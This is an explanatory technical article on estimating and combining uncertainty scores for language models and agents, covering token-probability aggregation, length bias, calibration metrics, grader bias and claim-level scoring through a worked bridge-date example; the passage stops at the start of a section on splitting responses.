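# Combining and thresholding uncertainty signals in language model systems, from tokens to whole runs

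## Levels, signals and decisions

Uncertainty estimation for language models means assigning numbers to a model's output that indicate how likely it is to be wrong. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message, to complete a task. Most methods for estimating uncertainty come from the simpler setting where a model gives one answer to one question. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, surveyed 120 papers and found almost no work on agents before 2024, followed by rapid growth into 2026.

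An agent's language model gives a probability for each token, but its operator has to decide about whole actions, such as whether to send an email. The token probabilities therefore have to be converted into a signal that can inform that decision. At every stage of the conversion, it helps to identify which event the number is the probability of.

### One task at five levels

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when the Forth Bridge opened, write a short paragraph about it for a newsletter, and email the paragraph to the editor. The user means the railway bridge in Scotland, which opened in 1890. A road bridge beside it opened in 1964. The agent searches, opens the page on the road bridge by mistake, and writes that the Forth Bridge opened in 1964.

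| Level | In the bridge task | Signals | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The next word or part-word, such as "1964" | Next-token probability, entropy | Pause to look something up |
| Span or claim | The date, or the statement that the bridge opened then | Combined token probabilities, stated confidence, a trained scorer | Keep, flag, check or delete the claim |
| Sample | One of several paragraphs drawn from the same prompt | Agreement among the samples | Show an answer, abstain, pass to a larger model |
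| Step | The search, the writing, the sending | Any of the above, applied to one action | Accept, retry, ask a person |
| Run | The whole task, from request to sent email | Combined step scores, or a scorer that reads the full record | Continue, stop, hand over |

Token probabilities are the rawest of these signals. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are: H = −Σ p log₂ p. If the model puts 0.9 on "1890" and 0.1 on "1964", the entropy is 0.47 bits. If four different verbs are equally likely elsewhere in the sentence, the entropy there is 2 bits, even though the choice of verb doesn't matter. Once the page on the road bridge is in front of the model, it only has to copy the date, and the probability of "1964" might well be 0.99.

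Agreement among samples can be measured from text alone. The operator has the model write the paragraph ten times and calculates the vote share, the fraction of versions that give the same date. Here all ten would probably give 1964, because they all start from the wrong page. Repeating the search as well could expose the error, but Lin and colleagues point out that resampling whole runs takes more compute as the runs get longer.

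A third option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Stated confidence takes almost no extra computation and works through any interface, but it is systematically overconfident. Models tend to give high, round figures, and Lin and colleagues note that the problem can grow over many steps. They also describe a hybrid in which the model sees a question and a proposed answer, and the confidence is the probability it assigns to the word "True", which again requires access to token probabilities.

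Finally, developers can train a separate scorer on labelled examples to predict whether an output is correct. Some scorers use only the text, while others, usually called probes, use the model's hidden states, the internal activations from which it computes its output. Probes need little enough compute to run at every step. But Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can also judge actions in long runs with tools, so using probes in a task like this one relies on an untested assumption.

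The right action depends on the cause of the uncertainty as well as the size of the score, and an operator can't identify the cause from a single low score. Lin and colleagues separate ambiguity in a request, which calls for a clarifying question, from missing knowledge, which calls for a search or for handing the case to someone else. The request in the bridge task was ambiguous. Asking "Which bridge do you mean?" would have settled it, whereas a larger model might have given a more fluent answer to the wrong question.

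How easily a mistake can be undone also matters. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but sending an email to the wrong person may not be, even if the two mistakes are equally likely. Lin and colleagues therefore adopt a different target for control, the intervention advantage, which is the expected utility of intervening now minus that of carrying on. A 20% risk of error might be acceptable when the agent opens a web page but far too high when it sends an email, which is one reason why choosing cut-offs is a separate problem.

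### What outside users can obtain

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, can read its token probabilities and hidden states directly. Users of closed models see only what the provider returns, and providers have been returning less.

Google is the clearest case. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A log probability is the logarithm of the token's probability, so −0.105 corresponds to a probability of 0.9. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the developer J_Kvt later reported that the feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply on Google's developer forum was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities.

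OpenAI's *Create a model response* still documents a format that lists each token with its log probability and the leading alternatives, but only some models can return this data. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave log probabilities out of any request in which the model reasons before answering. They can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who wants token probabilities from this family must therefore do without reasoning, even on hard tasks that call for it.

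Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the corresponding response field empty. It also returns only one output per call, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature (the setting that controls how random sampling is) below 1. Users can therefore still measure agreement among samples, but only by making repeated calls at the default temperature.

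A developer who can't get a model's token probabilities loses a useful signal. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compared confidence measures across more than 50 models and found that measures based on token probabilities beat stated confidence both as probabilities and as rankings. The developer can have a second, open model score the text instead, but the result is the second model's probability of writing those words.

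OpenAI now sells a Decisions API, built on GPT-6 Luna, that takes some context and a question with a bounded answer. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it can return an estimated probability that a condition is true, a choice among fixed options, or a rating against a rubric. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked it whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. The storage company Box told OpenAI that it uses the service to route business documents and sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. Box's evaluation covered 30 insurance certificates and concerned speed and accuracy rather than calibration. A user would have to check on labelled cases whether those marked 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

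### Calibration and discrimination

That check is a test of calibration. A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

Pr(correct | score = p) = p, for every value p that the score takes.

Calibration alone is not very useful. If 60% of a model's claims are correct, a program that prints 0.6 beside every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the false ones. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct cases above incorrect ones. A score can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, for example when all its values are far too high.

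In an example with twenty claims, twelve are correct. The constant score gives every claim 0.6. An overconfident score gives 0.95 to ten claims, nine of them correct, and 0.85 to the other ten, three of them correct. A corrected version keeps the two groups but gives each its observed accuracy, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate when answering half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
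| Constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. For the overconfident score, with bins a tenth wide, the formula gives ½ × |0.90 − 0.95| + ½ × |0.30 − 0.85| = 0.30. The result depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and Lin and colleagues warn that these choices can change which method scores best.

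The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct case as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, and it is zero for a calibrated score. Resolution, which is subtracted, measures how well a score separates easy cases from hard ones. The base-rate term depends only on the overall accuracy, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the overconfident score the sum is 0.1525 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.3025. That is worse than the useless constant, because the inflated values add more to the sum than the good separation subtracts. Correcting them removes the first term and leaves 0.15.

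AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It equals the chance that a random correct case scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. The twelve correct and eight incorrect claims form 96 pairs. The overconfident score puts 63 in the right order, ties 30 and reverses 3, which gives (63 + 15) / 96 = 0.8125. The corrected score has the same AUROC because giving the two groups new scores did not change their order. Length bias can confound AUROC. If long outputs both score lower and fail more often, a measure of length can look like a measure of quality.

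The risk–coverage curve is closer to what an operator sees. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, starting from the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. Answering every case gives a risk of 0.40, and answering only the top half by either informative score lowers it to 0.10. The constant score doesn't rank the cases, so half of them must be picked at random, and the expected risk stays at 0.40.

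A related measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is calculated by rejecting cases in order, starting with the least confident, and counting each rejected case as corrected. The ratio is the area gained over random rejection divided by the area that a perfect ranking would gain. When every case is either right or wrong, it equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.625 in the example. Amit and colleagues found that the two measures were almost perfectly correlated and focused on AUROC.

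Better calibration can come with worse discrimination outside toy examples too. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks such as matrix multiplication and DNA translation, in which a program can compute the correct answer for every unit of a long output. Binned calibration, which replaces a raw score with the accuracy observed in its bin, gave the lowest ECE of the methods they tried but worsened the ranking. Some worsening is expected because cases in the same bin receive the same score.

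They also compared reasoning models with otherwise identical models without the reasoning mechanism. With reasoning, precision (the share of generated units that were correct) rose by 78.2% in relative terms and ECE improved by 60.8%, but AUROC fell by 23.3%. In a statistical mediation analysis, the higher precision accounted for the better calibration, and reasoning had no significant further effect. ECE can therefore improve because a model makes fewer mistakes, even as its confidence becomes less useful for finding the remaining ones. It is less certain how far this extends beyond such tasks. The ranking of confidence measures agreed fairly well with results on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

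### The event behind the number

In the bridge task, the 0.99 on "1964" is the probability that the model writes that token next, given the request, the wrong page and the words so far. A vote share of ten out of ten estimates the probability that another paragraph written from the same page would give the same date. The Decisions API answers a yes-or-no question with an estimate for the condition the developer typed, so "does the paragraph match the source?" and "does the paragraph answer the user?" get separate estimates. The operator cares whether the paragraph answers the user, and none of the signals from the writing step measures that.

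Three operations connect such signals to decisions. Aggregation turns many scores at one level into one score at a higher level, for example by taking the mean or the minimum of the token probabilities in a claim. Calibration, used here to mean a fitting procedure, maps a score to how often similar cases were correct in a labelled set. Thresholding picks the value at which the system changes what it does. The order can vary, and calibrating claim scores before combining them generally gives a different result from combining them first.

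Granularity mismatch means computing, labelling or calibrating a score at one level and using it for a decision at another without adjusting for the difference. Suppose each paragraph contains five claims and 90% of all claims are correct. Then 90% of paragraphs are free of error if the wrong claims fill whole paragraphs, but only 50% are if no two wrong claims share a paragraph. An editor therefore can't work out from claim-level accuracy alone how many paragraphs are safe to print. A similar problem arises between an agent's steps and its runs, so run-level calibration needs evidence from whole runs.

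Evaluation can suffer from the same mismatch. Amit and colleagues computed AUROC in two ways, once by pooling units from all responses and once by comparing only units within the same response. A score can do well on the pooled version just by giving lower values to everything in the harder problems. On that version, whole lines were significantly easier to rank than the smallest meaningful units, such as single matrix entries. Within single responses, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7 on those smallest units, where 0.5 is chance. So a developer who deletes individual low-scoring claims because the pooled AUROC is good may be deleting almost at random.

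The labels used to fit a calibration map can introduce the mismatch. Suppose reviewers grade past paragraphs by comparing each one with the page the agent opened. They would mark "1964" as correct because the page gives that date, even though the page is about the wrong bridge. A map fitted to their labels could be accurate for the writing step and still assign 95% to this paragraph, so an agent with a 90% threshold would send it.

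## From token probabilities to one score for a response

A response of twenty tokens comes with twenty probabilities, but deciding whether to show it or hold it back requires a single score. Most systems compute that score with one of a few simple aggregation rules. The choice of rule often changes which of two responses is rated safer, and much of this effect comes from response length.

### The standard formulas

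Let T be the number of tokens in a response, and let p_t be the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. Suppose a five-token response has probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.30, 0.99 and 0.97, and a longer response has the same five tokens plus fifteen more at 0.99 each.

| Rule | Formula | Five tokens | Twenty tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | 0.28 | 0.24 |
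| Geometric mean | (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T) | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | the smallest p_t | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% quantile | the value with a tenth of the p_t below it | 0.57 | 0.98 |

The product is the probability that the model would write this response word for word when sampling at temperature 1. Each p_t already depends on the tokens before it, so multiplying them doesn't assume that tokens are independent. Using the product as a confidence score assumes that the exact wording matters. Even if a model puts nearly all its probability on one date, it may split that probability between "The bridge opened in 1890" and "It opened in 1890", which lowers the score of each. Software usually adds the logarithms instead of multiplying, then flips the sign to get the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log p_t, which is higher when the product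 is lower.

The geometric mean, or length-normalised likelihood, is the exponential of the average log probability. Its reciprocal is the perplexity, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists among the measures that need only one output. Using the geometric mean as a score means assuming that every token deserves equal weight and that length carries no information of its own. The result is the constant per-token probability that would give the same product (0.77 over five tokens in the example), not the probability of any event.

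A single token can lower the arithmetic mean by only a limited amount. If the doubtful token fell from 0.30 to 0.001, the arithmetic mean would drop from 0.85 to 0.79, while the geometric mean would drop from 0.77 to 0.25. The minimum makes the opposite assumption, that a response is only as reliable as its least likely token. Quantiles lie in between and assume that a known share of the tokens accounts for the risk. The 10% quantile of the five-token response is still low, but in a twenty-token response a single low value would not affect it.

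Mean entropy, (H₁ + … + H_T) / T, uses the whole distribution at each position instead of only the chosen token's probability. High entropy doesn't always mean doubt about the content, since it can come from a harmless choice of wording, such as the verb in the bridge paragraph. If the verb has an entropy of 2 bits, the date has 0.47 bits and the other eight tokens in the sentence have none, then the mean is about 0.25 bits, and four-fifths of it comes from the verb.

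The fifteen extra tokens in the table don't resolve the doubtful one, yet a system that shows every response with a geometric mean above 0.9 would show the long response and hold back the short one. If each p_t were the chance that token t is correct, the chance that all five tokens in the short response are correct would be between 0.23, which is 1 minus the sum of the five error rates, and 0.30, the minimum p_t. The product falls inside that range, but both means are far above it.

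### Length bias in both directions

The product of token probabilities is biased against long outputs. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, scores 0.13, less than half the score of the five-token response, even though none of its tokens is doubtful.

Averaging can reverse the length bias and favor longer responses. A one-token answer at 0.80 has a geometric mean of 0.80, but if the same token appears in a sentence with nineteen others at 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.98. The minimum also has a length bias, because a longer output has more chances to include an unlikely token. If each token independently had a 2% chance of falling below 0.5, the minimum would be below 0.5 in about 10% of five-token responses and 87% of hundred-token responses.

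Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, measured how these biases affect the decision to pass a query to a larger model. In a cascade, a small model answers every query, and the system defers to a larger, more expensive model when the small model's score falls below a threshold. They used two sizes of FLAN-T5, a model family that is now old and small. For each rule, they moved the threshold from deferring nothing to deferring everything and plotted the quality of the final answers against the share of queries deferred. The figures below show the change in the area under that curve compared with deferring at random.

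| Dataset | Sum of logs | Average of logs | Minimum | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence inference) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| WMT (French to English) | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

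Summing the logs of the token probabilities ranks outputs exactly as multiplying the probabilities does, and averaging the logs ranks them as the geometric mean does. In French-to-English translation, mostly long outputs were deferred when the sum was used, and mostly short ones when the average was used. Gupta and colleagues found that this was partly because the small model was least certain at the start of a translation and grew more confident as it went on, so short outputs had lower averages.

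Some preference for deferring long outputs was justified, because the longest translations often got stuck repeating a phrase. A rule with access to both models' quality scores would also have favored deferring long outputs, though less strongly than the sum did. The minimum caught repetitions and unknown characters well, since these tended to have low probabilities. No single quantile did well on every dataset. The 0.8 quantile was the best of the simple rules on MNLI and the worst on Swahili questions.

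Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to combine the quantiles with the sum and the average. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the training label was 1 only when the large model was right and the small model was wrong, so the network estimates whether deferring would help, not just whether the small model is wrong. If both models would get a question wrong, deferring it uses more compute without producing a right answer.

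Among the rules that use token probabilities alone, the learned rule was best or tied for best on 10 of 17 datasets. It did well more consistently than the other rules, but it lost to the plain sum on all three TyDiQA languages. The large percentage gains on TriviaQA call for some caution, since both models did poorly there and the area rose only from 0.073 with the sum to 0.097 with the learned rule. The choice of inputs also mattered, because the network performed poorly in many cases when the researchers gave it the raw list of probabilities, padded with zeros to a fixed length.

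### Subtracting the length trend

A simpler correction keeps the original rule and removes the part of the score that length predicts. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a straight line to the uncertainty scores u of past outputs, with length as the only predictor, and use what is left over:

corrected u = u − (α × length + β)

Suppose the fitted line is 0.2 + 0.08 × length. A ten-token translation with a negative log-likelihood of 1.5 is 0.5 above the 1.0 the line predicts. A forty-token translation at 3.0 is 0.4 below its predicted 3.4. After the correction, the shorter translation looks more doubtful, even though its raw uncertainty was lower.

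They measured the trends on translation, summarisation and mathematics. For Llama 3.1 8B translating from Czech to English, the slope against length, on a normalised scale, was 0.467 for negative log-likelihood, −0.070 for perplexity and −0.083 for mean entropy. The trends for the two averaged measures were much weaker and ran in the opposite direction, which matches the overcorrection that Gupta and colleagues saw.

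Length sometimes predicts quality, and then the correction shouldn't remove all of its effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, probably because harder problems need more steps. In summarisation, quality rose slightly with length. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length and subtract that prediction as well, so that outputs keep a higher uncertainty if their length usually goes with poor quality. Unlike the first line, which needs no labels, the second needs quality scores for a set of past outputs.

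The main results use the prediction rejection ratio, the ranking measure described earlier. With translation quality judged by the COMET metric, the correction raised the ratio by an average of 0.09 for the negative log-likelihood, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean entropy. On GSM8K, it raised the ratio by 0.09 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean entropy, but not at all for the negative log-likelihood. That makes sense, because the negative log-likelihood and the error rate both already rise with length. A measure of agreement among samples, which had little length trend before the correction, barely changed on translation or GSM8K.

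The method requires knowing whether response quality varies with length on a given task. Vashurin and colleagues treat translation quality as independent of length, and for most of their datasets the trends were small. But for German-to-English translation in the 2019 set, COMET scores for Llama's output fell as length increased, with a slope of −0.176, so the label-free version would remove a real signal. A straight line may also fit badly for dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall in phases.

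### When the grader has the same bias

All these comparisons depend on labels that mark each output as correct or incorrect. Researchers often get the labels from an automatic grader that compares each output with a reference answer, and the grader can have a length bias of its own.

ROUGE-L, a common grader, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Its F1 version combines recall, the share of the reference that the answer covers, with precision, the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is "1890", the answer "1890" scores 1. The answer "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" has full recall, but only one of its six words matches, so its F1 is 0.29. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the grader marks this correct answer as wrong.

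Suppose there are eight answers, four correct and four incorrect, with two short and two long in each group. A score that only measures length, treating longer answers as more uncertain, has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. If the grader marks the two long correct answers as wrong, the labels become two correct and six incorrect. The length score then puts 8 of the 12 pairs in the right order and ties the other 4, for an AUROC of (8 + 2) / 12 = 0.83. The AUROC rises only because the grader's mistakes correlate with length.

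Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved the general version of this result. If a grader's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any method. If the errors are correlated with the score, they bias the measured AUROC, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Length is one possible cause of this correlation. Vocabulary or writing style could be another when a language model both states its confidence and grades the answers.

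They then tested 8 uncertainty methods with 7 graders, using 4 question-answering datasets and 4 models. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Counting tokens or characters was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text embeddings, but came last when language models did the grading. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed rank the most. Four people also labelled each of 450 outputs, and language model graders agreed with them most closely.

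Santilli and colleagues recommend such graders, provided researchers first check them against human labels on the same task. Using the same model to produce the uncertainty score and grade the answers is also risky, since its mistakes in the two tasks could coincide. Their experiments covered only questions with short, definite answers. The size of the distortion is harder to estimate for summaries or translations, where even people disagree about what counts as correct.

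### Weighting the tokens

Even after correcting for length, the worked example has another problem, because "the" counts as much as the date. Several rules still average over the tokens but give more weight to those that carry the meaning.

SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) removes each token from the response in turn and uses a separate model to measure how much the meaning changes. It scales these relevance values to sum to one and uses them as weights on the negative log probabilities. In the full version SAR also compares several sampled responses. MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) gets the importance of each token from a small trained model and mixes it with equal weighting:

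weight of token t = 1/(2T) + importance of token t / 2

Suppose the doubtful token in the five-token response has a relevance of 0.80 and each of the others has 0.05. Converted back into a probability, the weighted average is 0.38 with SAR's weights and 0.54 with MARS's, compared with 0.77 for the plain geometric mean. Adding the fifteen tokens, each also with a relevance of 0.05, raises the scores to 0.57 and 0.73. Weighting reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it, because the weights must sum to one and many unimportant tokens together receive a sizeable share of the total weight.

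SAR has had mixed results. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with perplexity and many other measures. With Llama-3.2-3B, SAR's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.85 and perplexity's was 0.78. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, SAR got 0.40, worse than chance, while perplexity got 0.61. SAR's AUROC did not collapse in this way with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. SAR may have done badly on MGSM because nearly every token matters in a calculation, and a model of general sentence meaning may not detect that changing one digit has made the answer wrong.

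LARS (Learnable Response Scoring) replaces the hand-written formula with a small transformer that takes the question, the response and the probability of each token as input. It learns from labelled examples to predict whether the response is correct. It can learn, for instance, that a low probability matters more on a date than on an article such as "the". Like any trained scorer, it can also learn patterns that hold only for the tasks and models in its training data.

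### Keeping the order of the tokens

A mean, minimum or quantile does not depend on the order of the tokens. Srey and colleagues built a scorer, SIVR, that processes the tokens in sequence. For each token, it takes the entropy, two measures of how much the model's hidden states vary from layer to layer (one for their overall spread and one for their direction), and a compressed version of the hidden states themselves. A small transformer then turns the whole sequence into one score. In one of their examples, a false statement that places the city of Praia in Portugal, the spread jumps at the word "Portugal", which an average over the sentence would hide.

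SIVR's average AUROC across three models was 0.795, compared with 0.764 for the best competing method. Srey and colleagues didn't test the scorer with the tokens shuffled, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from token order rather than the new features. They also graded TriviaQA and SciQ answers with ROUGE-L, the kind of grader that Santilli and colleagues warn about.

The scorer did much worse when Srey and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Its average AUROC with Ministral-8B fell to 0.59. A version that used only the hidden states fell to 0.49, about chance, and a version that used only the entropy and the two variation measures did best, at 0.61. The method gave usable results with 128 labelled examples, so a developer with a few hundred from the actual task could still benefit. It needs access to hidden states, so it can't be used with the closed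 models.

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) changes the token-level signal before combining it. It adds small random changes to the weights in a model's attention layers and compares the predictions of several altered copies. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the separate predictions is the aleatoric part, which comes from the task having several acceptable continuations. The difference is the epistemic part, which measures how much the copies disagree.

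Suppose one copy gives 0.9 to "1890" and 0.1 to "1964", and another gives the reverse. Their average gives each year 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each copy has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.53 bits. If both copies rate four verbs as equally likely, the total is 2 bits but the epistemic part is zero, because the copies agree. Using only the epistemic part removes much of the harmless variation that inflates mean entropy.

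In a first version, Zhang and colleagues averaged the epistemic part of the uncertainty over the tokens. With Llama-3.2-1B on a set of competition mathematics problems, this average had an AUROC of 0.62, against 0.57 for mean entropy and 0.55 for the average log probability. On GSM8K the margins were smaller, with AUROCs of 0.74, 0.73 and 0.71 respectively.

They now add the token values instead of averaging them. To support this, they prove that the sum is an unbiased estimate of the model's uncertainty about the question, meaning that it is right on average over all the responses the model might give. The proof doesn't show that the sum will rank a good response above a bad one. The sum also depends on the response's length again, which may help in mathematics, where longer solutions are wrong more often.

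### A theoretical argument for the product

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the whole-response likelihood needs no length correction. They start from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule penalises a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome, and it is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected penalty. Each proper scoring rule yields a measure of uncertainty, which is the penalty a model would expect if its own distribution were the true one.

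The most common choice is the logarithmic score, −log p(y), where y is the response that occurs. Its expected value is the entropy over all possible responses. There are too many possible responses to list, so methods based on entropy must estimate the entropy from many samples.

Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one score instead. The penalty is 0 if the response that occurs is the one the model rated most likely, written y*, and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is therefore

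1 − p(y*),

and it depends on a single response. Ranking by this value gives the same order as ranking by −log p(y*). Finding y* exactly would require an enormous search, so they approximate it with greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token at every position. They call the result G-NLL:

G-NLL = −Σ log (the highest token probability at position t)

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has four equally likely endings, so each complete response starting with A has probability 0.15. B has one ending with probability 0.9, so that complete response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A and misses it. Still, Aichberger and colleagues report that G-NLL matched or beat methods that need many samples, with a fraction of the computation.

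The argument explains why someone might use the unnormalised likelihood, and why they should take it from the greedy output rather than a random sample. It is less convincing as a guide to which answers are correct. The zero-one score counts two wordings of the same fact as different outcomes, so 1 − p(y*) is the chance that a sampled response would differ from y* in any way. For a long paragraph, that chance is close to 1 even if the model is certain of every fact. The measure also leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which Aichberger and colleagues consider too hard to estimate. G-NLL can therefore be very low for a wrong answer if the model has learned something false or has opened the page on the wrong bridge.

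Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar premises. They argue that because the log scores of the tokens add up to the log score of the sequence, only the geometric mean keeps outputs of different lengths comparable. But additivity supports only the sum. Dividing by the length is a further choice, and it changes the quantity from the probability of the whole response to an average rate per token. Neither quantity is the probability that the response is correct, so the choice between them has to be based on data from the task.

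### When the minimum is the right rule

Yadav and colleagues also found that the minimum token probability was a worse calibrated measure of confidence than the geometric or arithmetic mean. They tested several ways of computing confidence on 200 questions from each of three datasets and averaged the expected calibration error. For LLaMA-3-8B, the error was 0.187 with the geometric mean, 0.211 with the arithmetic mean and 0.567 with the minimum. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.189, 0.203 and 0.322, respectively. The minimum made both models look much less confident than their accuracy justified. One of the datasets was GSM8K, where solutions could run to 512 tokens, and an output that long will nearly always include an unlikely token.

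This result concerns the raw numbers, and a different task can reverse it. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty measures on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL, using five models from OpenAI and Google. Tests decided whether each Python or Java program was correct, and SQL output had to match that of a reference query, so no label depended on overlap with a reference text. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how far calibration and ranking can diverge.

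| Language | Accuracy | ECE, geometric mean | ECE, minimum | AUROC, geometric mean | AUROC, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.91 | 0.015 | 0.824 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Java | 0.53 | 0.435 | 0.249 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SQL | 0.45 | 0.521 | 0.251 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

In Python, the geometric mean is almost perfectly calibrated but ranks the programs barely better than chance, while the minimum ranks them much better despite very poor calibration. The likely explanation is that the geometric mean is high for nearly every program. That happens to match the 91% accuracy in Python, but such high values are badly overconfident in SQL, where fewer than half of the queries are right. The minimum is low for nearly every program, so its calibration improves as accuracy falls. For all five models, the minimum had a higher calibration error than the geometric mean in Python and a lower one in Java and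 SQL.

A developer who only needs to rank outputs can ignore the raw calibration. One who needs probabilities can calibrate the minimum on labelled cases, which corrects values that are all too low, but no increasing calibration map can fix a score that ranks bad outputs above good ones. The minimum had a higher AUROC than the geometric mean in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language.

The minimum token probability makes most sense as a score when one wrong token ruins the whole output. A program with one wrong variable name may fail every test, and a phone number with one wrong digit is useless even if the model assigned high probabilities to the other digits. An average is more sensible for a summary in which one awkward word does little harm. The minimum falls as outputs get longer, so developers should compare outputs of similar length or correct for the difference.

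The rule also works only if low probabilities indicate real doubt. If four verbs are equally likely in the bridge sentence, the chosen verb has a probability of 0.25. The minimum would then come from the verb, and a date at 0.30 would not affect the score. One solution is to score the date separately, and the next section covers scores for parts of a response. Bouchard and colleagues tested a variant that takes the minimum of a rescaled entropy, computed from the few most likely tokens at each position. It was the best of the measures based on a single output in 12 of the 15 combinations, although it can also treat a free choice between words as doubt.

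Their strongest methods avoid the problem by comparing what programs do. The model writes one program greedily and ten more by sampling, and a second model judges which of them would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. Functional entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups:

functional entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

P(C) is the share of the programs in group C. If eleven programs fall into groups of eight, two and one, the entropy is 0.76 in natural-log units. Dividing this entropy by its largest possible value, log 11, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.68. Two programs with different variable names but the same behaviour land in the same group, so their differences do not count as uncertainty.

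Functional entropy and two related measures had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations. In Python they reached 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for the minimum. The advantage was smaller in Java, where the minimum scored higher for two of the five models. These measures require extra sampling and calls to the judge, though five samples gave most of the benefit of ten. The judge rarely grouped programs that behaved differently, but in SQL it may have separated as many as 42% to 45% of responses that belonged together, which makes the model look less certain than it is.

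## Scoring spans and claims, and combining them

A single score for a long response doesn't show which part is likely to be wrong. Suppose the agent's paragraph about the Forth Bridge makes five claims and only the date is false. A score of 0.8 would be a fair average, but the editor would still have to check the claims one by one to find the false one. With a separate score for each claim, the system could look up the date again and leave the rest alone.

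*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) divides uncertainty estimation into three stages: splitting the response into units, scoring each unit, and combining the unit scores. A developer can choose a method for each stage separately, but a poor split limits how well the later stages can work.

### Splitting the response

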